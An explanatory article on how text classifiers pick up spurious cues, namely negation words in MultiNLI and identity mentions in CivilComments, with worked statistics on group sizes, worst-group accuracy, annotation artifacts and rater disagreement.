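# Negation words in MultiNLI and identity terms in CivilComments: how text classifiers learn spurious cues, and what debiasing achieves

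## The two classification tasks and how group failures are measured

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam". Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. They can pick up any feature of the text that tends to appear with a label in those examples, including spurious cues, which are features that do not determine the right label.

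MultiNLI and CivilComments are standard English datasets for studying spurious cues and testing debiasing methods, which try to make a classifier rely less on such cues. MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" and "nothing" are correlated with the label "contradiction". CivilComments is a collection of reader comments from news sites in which mentions of groups such as Muslims or gay people are correlated with the label "toxic".

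### Natural language inference and MultiNLI

Natural language inference is the task of judging how the meanings of two sentences relate. The first sentence is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if the premise leaves the matter open. Take the invented premise "The museum closed its east wing for repairs in March", with three hypotheses:

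- "Part of the museum was shut in March." (entailment)
- "The repairs cost more than the museum had planned." (neutral)
- "The museum never closed any of its rooms." (contradiction)

The third hypothesis contains "never", but a hypothesis can contradict this premise without any negation word ("Every room stayed open all through March"). It can also contain one and follow from the premise ("In March there was no access to the east wing"). Negation still affects the meaning, since removing "no" from that last sentence flips the label. The cue is spurious because the label depends on how the two sentences relate and can't be determined from the word alone.

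Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced MultiNLI, a dataset of about 433,000 sentence pairs, in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. It was modeled on SNLI, an earlier Stanford dataset whose premises all came from image captions and so described only concrete scenes. MultiNLI's premises come from ten kinds of written and spoken English, including telephone calls, government documents, fundraising letters, travel guides, *Slate* articles, the 9/11 Commission report and fiction.

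The hypotheses came from 387 crowd workers. For each premise, a worker wrote three sentences: one that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. Writing sentences to fit the labels kept the three labels equally common, but any habit workers had when making up false sentences also ended up in the data. One contradiction in the corpus, "No one noticed and it wasn't funny at all", was written for a telephone speaker's remark that someone had noticed and that it was really funny.

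For the official development and test sets, four more workers labelled each pair, and the majority among the five labels became the final label. This final label matched the writer's intended label for 92.6% of pairs, and 1.8% of pairs had no majority. The training pairs have only the writer's label.

Debiasing work mostly uses a different split of the data. The labels of the official test set are not public, and the leaderboards that score predictions on it do not break accuracy down by type of example. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) therefore pooled the official training and development sets, dropped pairs without a majority label, and randomly split the rest 50-20-30 into 206,175 training pairs, roughly 82,000 validation pairs and roughly 124,000 test pairs. They made the test set large so that it would have enough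 rare examples to measure accuracy on them.

They then sorted the pairs into groups that share a label and a cue value. The cue is present if the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", and absent otherwise, so the three labels give six groups. They ignored the premise. The cue list also leaves out "not" and contractions such as "didn't", so the MultiNLI contradiction "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later" counts as a pair without negation.

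The split is still in use. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, trained on it and listed the size of every group:

| Label | Training pairs without a negation word | Training pairs with a negation word |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 57,498 | 11,158 |
| Neutral | 66,630 | 1,992 |
| Entailment | 67,376 | 1,521 |

Their list numbers the groups without naming the labels. The labels here are inferred from Sagawa and colleagues' count of 1,521 for entailment with negation, and from the known association between negation words and contradiction. Contradictions make up about three quarters of the pairs with a negation word. The smallest group, entailment with negation, makes up 0.7% of the training data.

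### Toxicity classification and CivilComments

The second task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) define a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave a conversation. The invented comment "Muslims are too stupid to hold public office" is toxic, but "The Muslim families on our street organised the clean-up" is not. Both mention the same identity, so the identity term alone doesn't determine whether a comment is toxic.

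The comments come from Civil Comments, a commenting plugin for independent news sites. Readers posted them on about 50 English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017, according to the dataset's Hugging Face page. The company behind the plugin shut it down in 2017 and left the public comments as an open archive for research.

Jigsaw, the Google unit where Borkan and colleagues worked, added the labels. Crowd workers rated 1.8 million comments as "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". For about 450,000 of these comments, workers also selected from a list the identities, such as genders and races, that the text referred to. Because people identified these references instead of a keyword search, the annotations also cover phrases like "same-sex marriage". Jigsaw used a model to pick some of the 450,000 comments so that raters would see identities often, which means the comments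 are not a random sample.

Debiasing papers use the CivilComments-WILDS version of the dataset. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as one of ten datasets in a benchmark for models that face different data in use than in training. It has 269,038 comments for training, 45,180 for validation and 133,782 for testing. All comments on a news article go into the same split, so the test set has no comments on articles used in training. At least ten workers rated each comment, and a majority vote turned their ratings into a toxic or non-toxic label.

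Koh and colleagues defined groups by eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. They formed two of these by merging smaller categories to get larger groups. "Other religions", for instance, includes Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist and atheist. Pairing each identity with each of the two labels gives 16 groups, such as "toxic, mentions Christians" and "non-toxic, mentions Christians". The groups are based on the identity a comment mentions, regardless of who wrote it. Comments that mention an identity are toxic more often than comments in general, and the rate varies by identity.

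Unlike the six MultiNLI groups, these 16 groups overlap and do not cover all the data. One test-bed comment, "What do Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing?", belongs to two of them. Comments that mention none of the eight identities belong to no group and affect only a model's average score. The sizes of the 16 groups in the test set add up to 71,854, and since some comments count more than once, at least 46% of the test comments belong to no group.

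### Fine-tuning and standard training

Researchers usually build classifiers for these tasks from a pretrained model, most often BERT, a neural network that Google trained to fill in missing words in a large body of text. Sagawa and colleagues used BERT for MultiNLI, and Koh and colleagues used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, for CivilComments.

BERT turns a text, or a premise and hypothesis joined together, into lists of numbers that represent its contents. To make a classifier, researchers add a final layer that converts one of these lists into a probability for each label. Fine-tuning trains this layer and the rest of the network together on the labelled examples, usually in a few passes through the data.

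Standard training, also known as empirical risk minimization or ERM, looks for the settings of the network that give the lowest average loss over all training examples:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *x* is a text, *y* is its correct label, and θ is all the adjustable numbers in the network. The loss ℓ measures how wrong the model is on one example. For classifiers, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3.

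Nothing in the formula refers to groups, but their sizes matter all the same. Where the groups do not overlap, as in MultiNLI, the same average is a weighted sum of the average losses within the groups:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n} L_g(\theta)$$

The weight of group *g* is its share of the data, and *L* is its average loss. Entailment without negation therefore weighs 44 times as much as entailment with negation. If treating "no" and "never" as signs of contradiction lowers the loss on the 11,158 contradictions that contain such words, the overall loss can fall even when the loss on the 1,521 entailments that contain them rises considerably. Group size is only part of the explanation, though, because Sagawa and colleagues found that BERT could fit nearly every training pair in every group and still do much worse on new pairs from some groups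 than from others.

### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy is the share of all test examples that the model classifies correctly. Worst-group accuracy comes from computing that share separately for each group and taking the lowest result:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g} \frac{\text{correct predictions in group } g}{\text{examples in group } g}$$

An invented test set of 1,000 comments shows how far apart the two can be. For simplicity, it has one identity and four non-overlapping groups.

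| Group | Comments | Classified correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no mention of Muslims | 860 | 840 | 97.7% |
| Toxic, no mention of Muslims | 80 | 64 | 80.0% |
| Harmless, mentions Muslims | 40 | 10 | 25.0% |
| Toxic, mentions Muslims | 20 | 19 | 95.0% |
| All comments | 1,000 | 933 | 93.3% |

The classifier's average accuracy is 93.3%, but it labels three out of four harmless comments about Muslims as toxic. It correctly labels nearly every toxic comment about them, as expected if it uses the word "Muslim" as evidence of toxicity. Splitting the results by label alone would hide the failure, because accuracy on all 900 harmless comments is 94.4%.

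Suppose a second classifier gets 30 of those 40 comments right but makes 25 more mistakes than the first on the 860 harmless comments that do not mention Muslims. Its average accuracy is lower, at 92.8%, so someone choosing by average accuracy would keep the first classifier, even though the second has a worst-group accuracy of 75% compared with the first's 25%.

A site that deleted every comment the first classifier flags would remove 30 of the 40 harmless comments about Muslims, including much of the ordinary discussion by and about this minority. A classifier that instead fails on the toxic comments would leave attacks on Muslims on the site.

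Koh and colleagues divided each identity by label to separate two kinds of error. A model could have the same overall accuracy on two identities while wrongly flagging harmless comments about one and missing toxic comments about the other. Worst-group accuracy gives both errors equal weight, which a particular site may not want.

Worst-group accuracy is also noisy because it can depend on very few examples. The smallest CivilComments group, toxic comments that mention other religions, has 520 comments in the test set. At an accuracy near 60%, random sampling of those comments alone gives a standard error of about two percentage points. The lowest of 16 such estimates also tends to be one that is low partly by chance. Because of this noise, Koh and colleagues averaged their CivilComments results over five training runs, but this reduces only the randomness from training, not from the choice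 of test comments. Some studies define the groups differently, so worst-group figures are comparable only when the groups are the same.

A low score for one group does not prove that the model relies on a spurious cue. Comments about some identities may be harder to judge, and the people who labelled them may have disagreed more often. Koh and colleagues wanted to check this by training a model on each identity's comments alone, to see how well any model could do on them, but the groups were too small. Comments that mention Black people, for example, make up less than 4% of the training data.

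## Word counts in MultiNLI: negation and the contradiction label

MultiNLI workers had to write a definitely incorrect sentence about a premise, and one of the quickest ways was to deny something in it. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, give an example from SNLI, whose workers had the same writing task. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", and the contradiction is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." The writer kept the scene and added a negation. Entailed and neutral sentences can contain negation too, but workers had less reason to put it there.

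Gururangan and colleagues used the term "annotation artifacts" for patterns that the writing task leaves in a dataset, and negation is one of them. For entailments, workers replaced specific words with general ones ("animal" for "dog") and exact numbers with "some" or "at least". For neutral sentences, they added causes and purposes. The instructions probably encouraged some of this. SNLI's guidelines gave "There are animals outdoors" as the sample entailment for a premise about two dogs running through a field, and "animal" and "outdoors" became two of the most typical words in SNLI entailments. The sample contradiction, "The pets are sitting on a couch", contains no negation, so SNLI's workers can't have picked up the habit of negating from it.

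### The words most typical of contradictions

To find such words, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label in the training data:

$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

Here *p(w, c)* is the probability that word *w* and label *c* occur together, and the denominator is what that probability would be if the two were independent. The fraction equals *p(c | w) / p(c)*, so PMI is above zero when the label is more common among sentences with the word than in the data as a whole.

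Raw PMI ranks rare words highest, since a word that occurs once appears with only one label. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to each count, a method called add-100 smoothing. If a hypothetical word occurred ten times, always in contradictions, smoothing would change its counts for the three labels from 10, 0 and 0 to 110, 100 and 100, and its share of contradictions would fall from 100% to 35%. For a word with 9,000 of its 10,000 occurrences in contradictions, the share would fall only from 90% to 88%.

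The five words most strongly associated with contradiction in MultiNLI were "never" (in 5.0% of contradictions), "no" (7.6%), "nothing" (1.4%), "any" (4.1%) and "none" (0.1%). "Any" is not a negation word but often follows one. The SNLI list is more mixed. It includes "nobody" and "no", but also "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos behind SNLI show dogs. MultiNLI's premises share no such subject matter, but negation can contradict a premise on any subject.

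Even the top words are missing from most contradictions. Gururangan and colleagues took this as a sign that workers had many different shortcuts.

### Classifiers that read only the hypothesis

If the wording of a hypothesis reveals its label, a classifier should be able to guess the label without the premise. Gururangan and colleagues tested this by training fastText on hypotheses alone. FastText is a classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences. It labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly. On MultiNLI, it labeled 53.9% correctly in the test set drawn from the same genres as the training data and 52.3% in the test set drawn from other genres. Always choosing the most common label gives 34% to 35%.

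*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports the same kind of test, run at about the same time on ten datasets with a neural network that reads the words in order. The network's accuracy was 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI's development sets, close to fastText's.

Their wider survey suggests that giveaway words arise partly because people write hypotheses to fit a label. In SNLI, all 52 occurrences of "Nobody" that they counted were in contradictions. Multiple Premise Entailment also uses image captions, but its hypotheses were not written to fit a label, and people only judged the pairs. There the words were spread much more evenly over the labels, and the hypothesis-only model scored 42.4%, exactly the share of the most common label. The model also reached 86.6% on a dataset that researchers had generated automatically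 from templates, where the most common label made up 65.4%, so writing to a label isn't the only source of cues.

Gururangan and colleagues then asked how much of the success of full models, which read both sentences, came from pairs with such giveaways. They split each test set into an Easy set of pairs that fastText had classified correctly from the hypothesis alone and a Hard set of the remaining pairs. They trained three of the stronger neural networks of the time, all older than BERT, on the full training data. The MultiNLI figures here are for the test set with the same genres as the training data.

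| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, Easy | SNLI, Hard | MultiNLI, all | MultiNLI, Easy | MultiNLI, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention Model | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| Enhanced Sequential Inference Model | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| Densely Interactive Inference Network | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

On MultiNLI the gap between Easy and Hard is 23 to 30 percentage points. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models rely heavily on artifacts and that researchers had overestimated the models' ability to do inference.

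The gap is weaker evidence of reliance on giveaway words than it looks. FastText scores 0% on the Hard set by construction, so models that get 56% to 64% of it right must be using the premise to some extent. Hard pairs may also be harder for reasons unrelated to giveaway words, such as unusual phrasing or a doubtful label. And a pair with a giveaway word can also be easy because of its meaning. If the premise mentions a dog and the hypothesis an animal, the word "animal" hints at entailment, but a model can legitimately reach the same answer by using the fact that dogs are animals.

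### The size of the correlation

The hypothesis-only scores combine every cue in the wording. The group counts that Holstege and colleagues listed for the MultiNLI training split isolate the four negation words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". Turned into shares, they look like this:

| | Pairs with a listed negation word | Pairs without one |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 14,671 | 191,504 |
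| Contradiction | 76.1% | 30.0% |
| Neutral | 13.6% | 34.8% |
| Entailment | 10.4% | 35.2% |

A pair with one of these words is about two and a half times as likely to be a contradiction as a pair without one. But only 7.1% of all pairs contain one, and most contradictions do not. The words appear in 16.3% of contradictions, 2.9% of neutral pairs and 2.2% of entailments.

Mutual information combines how strong a cue is with how common it is. It is the average of the PMI over all combinations of cue and label, each weighted by how often it occurs:

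$$I(A; Y) = \sum_{a, y} p(a, y) \log_2 \frac{p(a, y)}{p(a)\,p(y)}$$

*A* is the presence or absence of a listed word, and *Y* is the label. The base-2 logarithm gives the result in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The label has an uncertainty of 1.585 bits, since the three labels are almost equally common. The uncertainty is 1.030 bits for pairs with a negation word and 1.581 bits for the other 93%, a weighted average of 1.542 bits. Knowing whether a pair contains a listed word therefore reduces uncertainty about the label by 0.043 bits, or 2.7%.

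The effect on accuracy is just as modest. A classifier that predicts "contradiction" whenever one of the four words appears and "entailment" otherwise gets 38.1% of the training pairs right, against 33.4% for predicting "entailment" every time. FastText beat the most common label by 17 to 18 points on the official MultiNLI test sets, so most of its advantage must have come from other features of the hypothesis, including negations outside the four-word list.

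### Which words count as negation

The four-word list comes from Gururangan and colleagues, who name "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" as examples of strong indicators of contradiction. Sagawa and colleagues defined the cue as those four words, and work that uses their split uses the same definition. The list omits "not" and "n't", the most common ways to negate an English sentence.

*Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues, 2021) uses a longer list of words: "not", "no", "doesn't", "don't", "never" and "any". At least one of them occurs in 31.5% of MultiNLI contradictions and in 10.4% of the other pairs. If the three labels were equally common, about 17% of all pairs would contain one of these words, and 60% of those pairs would be contradictions. This cue is more than twice as common as the four-word version, but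 less reliable. The two differences nearly cancel out, so the lists give similar amounts of information about whether a pair is a contradiction, about 0.047 bits for the longer list and about 0.043 for the shorter one.

*Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi, 2022) counts 17 words as negation. It adds "not", "none", "neither", "yet", "only", "unable" and forms of "refuse" and "fail", some of which came from research on fact-checking data. Neutral pairs with negation make up around 3.5% of the test set under this definition, compared with 1.0% of the training pairs under the four-word definition. The longer list also moves many ordinary sentences with "not" into the negation groups, although the groups keep the same names.

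### Whether the correlation is spurious

Negation changes what a sentence means, so it's fair to ask whether a classifier should be using it. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest position. They argue that in a language understanding task no single word should carry information about the label, because meaning depends on how words combine. A dataset that fits this description has the same label distribution for every word:

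$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{\text{number of labels}}$$

They list "not" among the words whose link to an entailment label they find problematic. They accept that such links can help someone who only wants accurate predictions on similar data. But they object that a model can exploit these links without understanding the language, so a test that contains them can't measure understanding.

They also model how the links arise. Suppose a word is equally common under every label, but a writer who is about to use it in anything other than a contradiction drops the sentence with probability *r* and starts again. Gardner and colleagues work this out for two labels. With three, each contradiction that contains the word is matched by 2(1 − *r*) surviving sentences with other labels, which gives

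$$p(\text{contradiction} \mid \text{word}) = \frac{1}{1 + 2(1 - r)} = \frac{1}{3 - 2r}$$

For the 76.1% in MultiNLI, *r* is about 0.84, as if workers had thrown away about five out of six negated sentences that were not contradictions. Gardner and colleagues suggest only that the outcome is similar, not that people write this way. More data from the same workers would therefore not help, since the share stays at 76% however many sentences they write.

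A larger dataset does make small imbalances easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues use a test that compares a word's observed share *p̂* for a label with the expected share *p*₀, given *n* occurrences:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0 (1 - p_0) / n}}$$

In SNLI, this test picked out many frequent words with slight imbalances that a ranking by PMI would miss, such as "for" and "to" in neutral sentences. In MultiNLI, the four negation words treated as one feature have a *z* of about 110, far above the test's threshold of about 5, which is corrected for testing 28,000 words.

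Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, object that this standard lumps together two kinds of cue. Some are irrelevant to the label, like a director's name in a film review. Others matter but don't settle the label alone. They separate the two with a pair of probabilities:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the word were replaced, among examples that have both the word and the label.
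- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word would produce the label, among examples that have neither.

Joshi and colleagues give the example of the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" with the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". This is a contradiction, but without "not" nobody could tell what the label should be. Negation is therefore often necessary for determining the label, but it is not sufficient. Joshi and colleagues call a feature spurious when its sufficiency is low, so they still count negation words as spurious, even though a model that ignored them would be wrong. They classify negation mostly by reasoning about examples, since measuring the probability of necessity or of sufficiency requires people to relabel edited sentences.

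Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, also note that some would call "not" a genuine sign of contradiction. They doubt that balancing single words across labels would solve the problem. In their toy dataset, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs equally often with both labels, but a model can still memorise the two-word phrases and then fail on "not very good". Balancing all longer combinations as well would eventually leave nothing to learn from.

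Joshi and colleagues are right that a classifier has to read the word "no", but the meaning of negation does not explain why contradictions are so common among sentences that contain it. Negating a whole hypothesis turns an entailment into a contradiction and vice versa, and leaves a neutral hypothesis neutral. If workers had negated sentences without regard to the label, the three labels would have stayed equally common among the negated sentences. The 76% share of contradictions therefore reflects which sentences workers chose to negate. Joshi and colleagues also attribute part of the correlation to this habit.

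It is less clear how far the pattern extends beyond crowdsourced data. The 2021 survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* states that negation words correlate with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text produced under more natural conditions. It cites Gururangan and colleagues and Poliak and colleagues, but both studied inference datasets, not naturally occurring text. Gururangan and colleagues also mention earlier work that found negation highly predictive in SICK, a dataset whose creators used rules to alter existing sentences. Crowd workers may therefore not be the only source of the correlation.

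### Why deleting the easy examples does not remove the cue

Gururangan and colleagues warned that trying to fix the problem by deleting training pairs whose wording reveals the label can create a new artifact. If someone removes every contradiction containing the word "no", the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, and a model can learn that "no" rules out contradiction.

Removing the 11,158 contradictions that contain a listed negation word from MultiNLI would leave 3,513 pairs with such a word, 57% of them neutral and 43% entailments. These words would then be a perfect sign that a pair is not a contradiction. Keeping 1,521 pairs with negation for each label would avoid this, but it would discard 69% of all pairs that contain a negation word, including many of the examples from which a model could learn how negation works.

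Deleting the easy pairs also discards correctly labelled examples that often contain real inferences, such as the step from "dog" to "animal". Gururangan and colleagues preferred to balance artifacts across the labels, or to change the instructions so that workers use a wider range of strategies. Gardner and colleagues point out that filtering SNLI could completely remove a word like "nobody", which occurs almost only in contradictions.

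Filtering can work better than that. Gardner and colleagues examined a subset of SNLI that other researchers had selected because its examples were ambiguous for a model during training. After they balanced the labels, far fewer words were detectably associated with a label than in a random sample of the same size.

### From counts to model behaviour

None of the word counts involve a trained model, so they can't show whether a classifier relies on the four negation words. They show only that it could gain 0.043 bits from them, and a classifier that reads both sentences well doesn't need them. Counting a model's answers isn't enough to show this reliance either. A classifier that made no mistakes would still answer "contradiction" for 76% of the training pairs with a listed word, because 76% of those pairs are contradictions.

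To test a model more directly, Gardner and colleagues gave single words as input to a network trained on SNLI. Its average probability for "contradiction" was 12.5 percentage points higher for the 50 words most strongly linked to that label than for the 50 least linked. They acknowledged that one-word inputs are very unnatural and that the network may treat the same words differently in a full sentence. Better evidence that a model relies on the cue comes from its errors on the 3,513 entailed and neutral pairs where following the cue would give the wrong label, and from changes in its answers when researchers edit the text.

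## Counts and annotator studies in CivilComments: identity mentions and the toxic label

Readers wrote the comments in CivilComments for their own reasons, whereas crowd workers wrote MultiNLI's hypotheses to fit a label. The link between identity mentions and toxicity must therefore come from what people post, which comments Jigsaw selected, or how the raters judged them.

### From ratings to labels

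Jigsaw showed each comment to several raters and recorded the share who called it toxic. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues, 2023) reports ten raters per comment, with more than 100 for some. VentureBeat's news report on the release of the individual ratings, *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, reports 3 to 10 raters for most comments and up to thousands for a few, from a pool of almost 9,000 people.

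A majority vote turns the share of raters who called a comment toxic into a binary label, with a threshold of one half. A comment that six out of ten raters called toxic then gets the same label as one that all ten did, and a comment that four out of ten called toxic is labeled non-toxic.

The dataset also records identity annotations as the share of raters who chose each identity. With a cutoff of one half, a comment gets no identity label if only a few raters recognise its veiled reference to an identity.

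### Toxicity rates by identity

Borkan and colleagues published the share of toxic comments for five identities. The group sizes in the CivilComments-WILDS test set give the share for the other identities.

| Identity mentioned | Toxic, Jigsaw's 1.8 million comments | Toxic, CivilComments-WILDS test set |
|---|---|---|
| All comments | 8.0% | |
| Christian | | 9.4% |
| Female | 13.7% | 13.8% |
| Other religions | | 14.9% |
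| Male | 15.0% | 15.4% |
| Transgender | 21.3% | |
| Heterosexual | 22.8% | |
| Muslim | | 23.3% |
| LGBTQ (merged group) | | 27.5% |
| White | | 28.2% |
| Gay or lesbian | 28.4% | |
| Black | | 31.5% |

Duchêne and colleagues repeated the count on a version with 2.0 million comments, and none of the five published rates changed by more than about 0.2 percentage points. The two versions share most of their comments, so the second count does not independently confirm the first.

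Even in the group with the highest rate, more than two thirds of the comments are harmless. In MultiNLI, a listed negation word makes "contradiction" the best guess, with a 76% chance of being right. In CivilComments, no identity on its own makes "toxic" the best guess. A mention can still tip the balance for a comment that already looks doubtful. Going by Borkan and colleagues' figures, the odds that a comment is toxic are about 4.6 times as high if it mentions gay people as they are for comments in general:

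$$\frac{0.284 / 0.716}{0.080 / 0.920} \approx 4.6$$

If the rest of a comment's wording gives it a 20% chance of being toxic (odds of 0.25), a classifier that treated the word "gay" as separate evidence would multiply those odds by 4.6. That would raise the chance to 53%, so the classifier would flag the comment because of that one word.

A high rate doesn't have to mean that commenters attack the group, as the rates for White and heterosexual people show. Comments about race often mention Black and White people together, and each such comment counts towards both rates. In *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, Shanmugam and Pierson (2021) used CivilComments as a second test case for a method from health statistics. They point out that the identity in a toxic comment need not be its target. One of their examples has the identity label "psychiatric or mental illness"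 because its writer calls the killing of a whale "mental sickness", but the insults are aimed at the boy who killed it.

The counts for kinds of toxicity show the same pattern. In Duchêne and colleagues' version of the data, 118,079 comments are labeled "insult" and only 14,761 are labeled "identity attack", which covers hateful remarks about someone because of their identity.

### Three possible sources of the correlation

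Borkan and colleagues trace unintended bias in toxicity models to much the same three sources: commenters, selection and raters. The toxicity rates alone can only partly separate them.

Jigsaw picked some comments for identity labelling with models trained on earlier rounds of identity labels. If those models responded only to whether a comment mentions an identity, they made such comments more common in the subset but left the share of toxic ones among them unchanged. The toxicity rates would be skewed only if the models picked up some kinds of mention more often, such as blunt terms rather than indirect phrases, and comments containing them were more or less toxic than the rest. Comparing the preselected comments with the others would test this, but the published rates combine the two groups.

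It is much harder to separate what commenters wrote from how raters judged it. Let π be the true share of toxic comments among those that mention a group, *m* the share of toxic comments that the raters miss, and *f* the share of harmless comments that they wrongly call toxic. The rate in the dataset is then

$$\text{observed rate} = \pi (1 - m) + (1 - \pi) f$$

Raters labeled 28.4% of comments that mention gay people as toxic, but the share that really are toxic also depends on how often raters miss toxic comments and flag harmless ones. If raters make no mistakes, the true share is 28.4%. But the same figure would result if only 8% were toxic, as in the data as a whole, and raters caught all of those but wrongly flagged about 22% of the harmless ones.

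Shanmugam and Pierson tried to get around this by adding assumptions. They treat toxicity like a disease that doctors often fail to diagnose. A toxic comment may go unlabelled, and the chance of that may differ between groups. With *y* for whether a comment is really toxic, *s* for whether it has the toxic label, *x* for its text and *g* for the group it mentions, they write

$$p(s = 1 \mid x, g) = p(y = 1 \mid x) \; p(s = 1 \mid y = 1, g)$$

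Fitting this product to the data gives an estimate of how many times more common toxicity is in one group than in another, but not of how common it is in any one group. Doubling one factor and halving the other gives the same fit, so the groups' estimates all share an unknown constant, which cancels when one is divided by another. By this estimate, toxicity is most common in comments that mention transgender, Black, Muslim or gay people.

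The equation holds only if *f* is zero, meaning that raters never call a harmless comment toxic. The method can therefore correct for raters who overlook attacks on a group, but it assumes that they never judge harmless comments about the group too harshly. It also assumes that the same text is equally likely to be toxic whichever group it mentions. Shanmugam and Pierson represented the text with vectors from a model already trained to predict toxicity labels, so the vectors may already encode the association between identity mentions and the toxic label. Their estimates are consistent with people attacking these groups more often, but they don't rule out harsh rating as a cause.

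At least part of the correlation between identity mentions and the toxic label very probably reflects real patterns in online comments. Borkan and colleagues describe the groups that models most often associate with "toxic", such as Black, gay and Jewish people, as frequent targets of online attacks. If that is right, the correlation will also appear in new comments on similar sites, and a classifier that uses it may be somewhat more accurate on average there. The argument against using it is that the classifier would mislabel more harmless comments about these groups as toxic.

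### Raters who belong to the groups

Rater bias is easier to study when different people rate the same comments. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) did this in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* with 25,500 comments from Civil Comments: 8,500 that mention African Americans, 8,500 that mention LGBTQ people and 8,500 that mention neither. To limit raters' exposure to abuse, they took only 30% of the comments from those with a high score from Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity classifier.

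Five raters from each of three pools judged every comment, which produced 382,500 annotations. Raters in one pool identified as African American, those in another as LGBTQ, and those in the control pool as neither. All were English speakers in the United States aged 18 to 35 who had passed a screening test. The toxicity scale ran from −2 (very toxic) to 1 (not toxic).

On average, the pools differed very little. The table gives the control pool's odds of choosing a more severe rating, divided by the other pool's odds. A value below 1 means the control pool was more lenient.

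| Rating | Control vs. LGBTQ pool | Control vs. African American pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.957 | 0.986 (not significant) |
| Identity attack | 0.905 | 0.942 |
| Insult | 0.930 | 1.066 |
| Profanity | 0.957 | 0.954 |
| Threat | 0.820 | 0.714 |

An odds ratio of 0.957 means a very small difference in practice. If the LGBTQ pool labeled 20% of comments toxic, the control pool would label 19.3% toxic.

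The pools differed more on individual comments than these averages suggest. The control pool's mean toxicity score differed by at least one point from the African American pool's on 12.4% of comments, and from the LGBTQ pool's on 12.5%. The control pool's score was higher about as often as it was lower. Some of these differences are due to chance, because two groups of five people from the same population would also sometimes differ by a point. But identity seems to play a part as well, since 71% of the comments with such large differences mention an identity, compared with about 49% of those on which the pools had the same mean.

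Two examples come from the 100 or so comments on which the pools differed most. Four out of five control raters called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, and none of the LGBTQ raters did. Another comment remarked, with feigned innocence, that a news story had left out that the killer was black and the victims were white. All five African American raters called it toxic, and none of the control raters did. By the judgment of the groups concerned, the control pool's label would be a false positive for the first comment and a false negative for the second.

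LGBTQ raters were slightly stricter overall than the control pool, which is evidence against the idea that comments about gay people have a toxicity rate of 28% mainly because outsiders judge them too harshly. However, the regression appears to cover all 25,500 comments, and only a third of them were chosen for mentioning LGBTQ people, so the overall result could understate a difference on those comments. Raters inside and outside the group may also share a bias, which a comparison between them can't detect.

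### Newer studies of disagreement

Later work found larger gaps between raters inside and outside a group. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups. Three members of the group discussed and three outsiders rated each post. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts, and outsiders chose "toxic" more often. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than members did to posts about Black people, LGBTQ people and women, but lower ones to posts about Asian people. For posts about Muslims, Latinos and Mexicans, the number of disagreements in which outsiders gave the higher rating was closer to the number in which members did.

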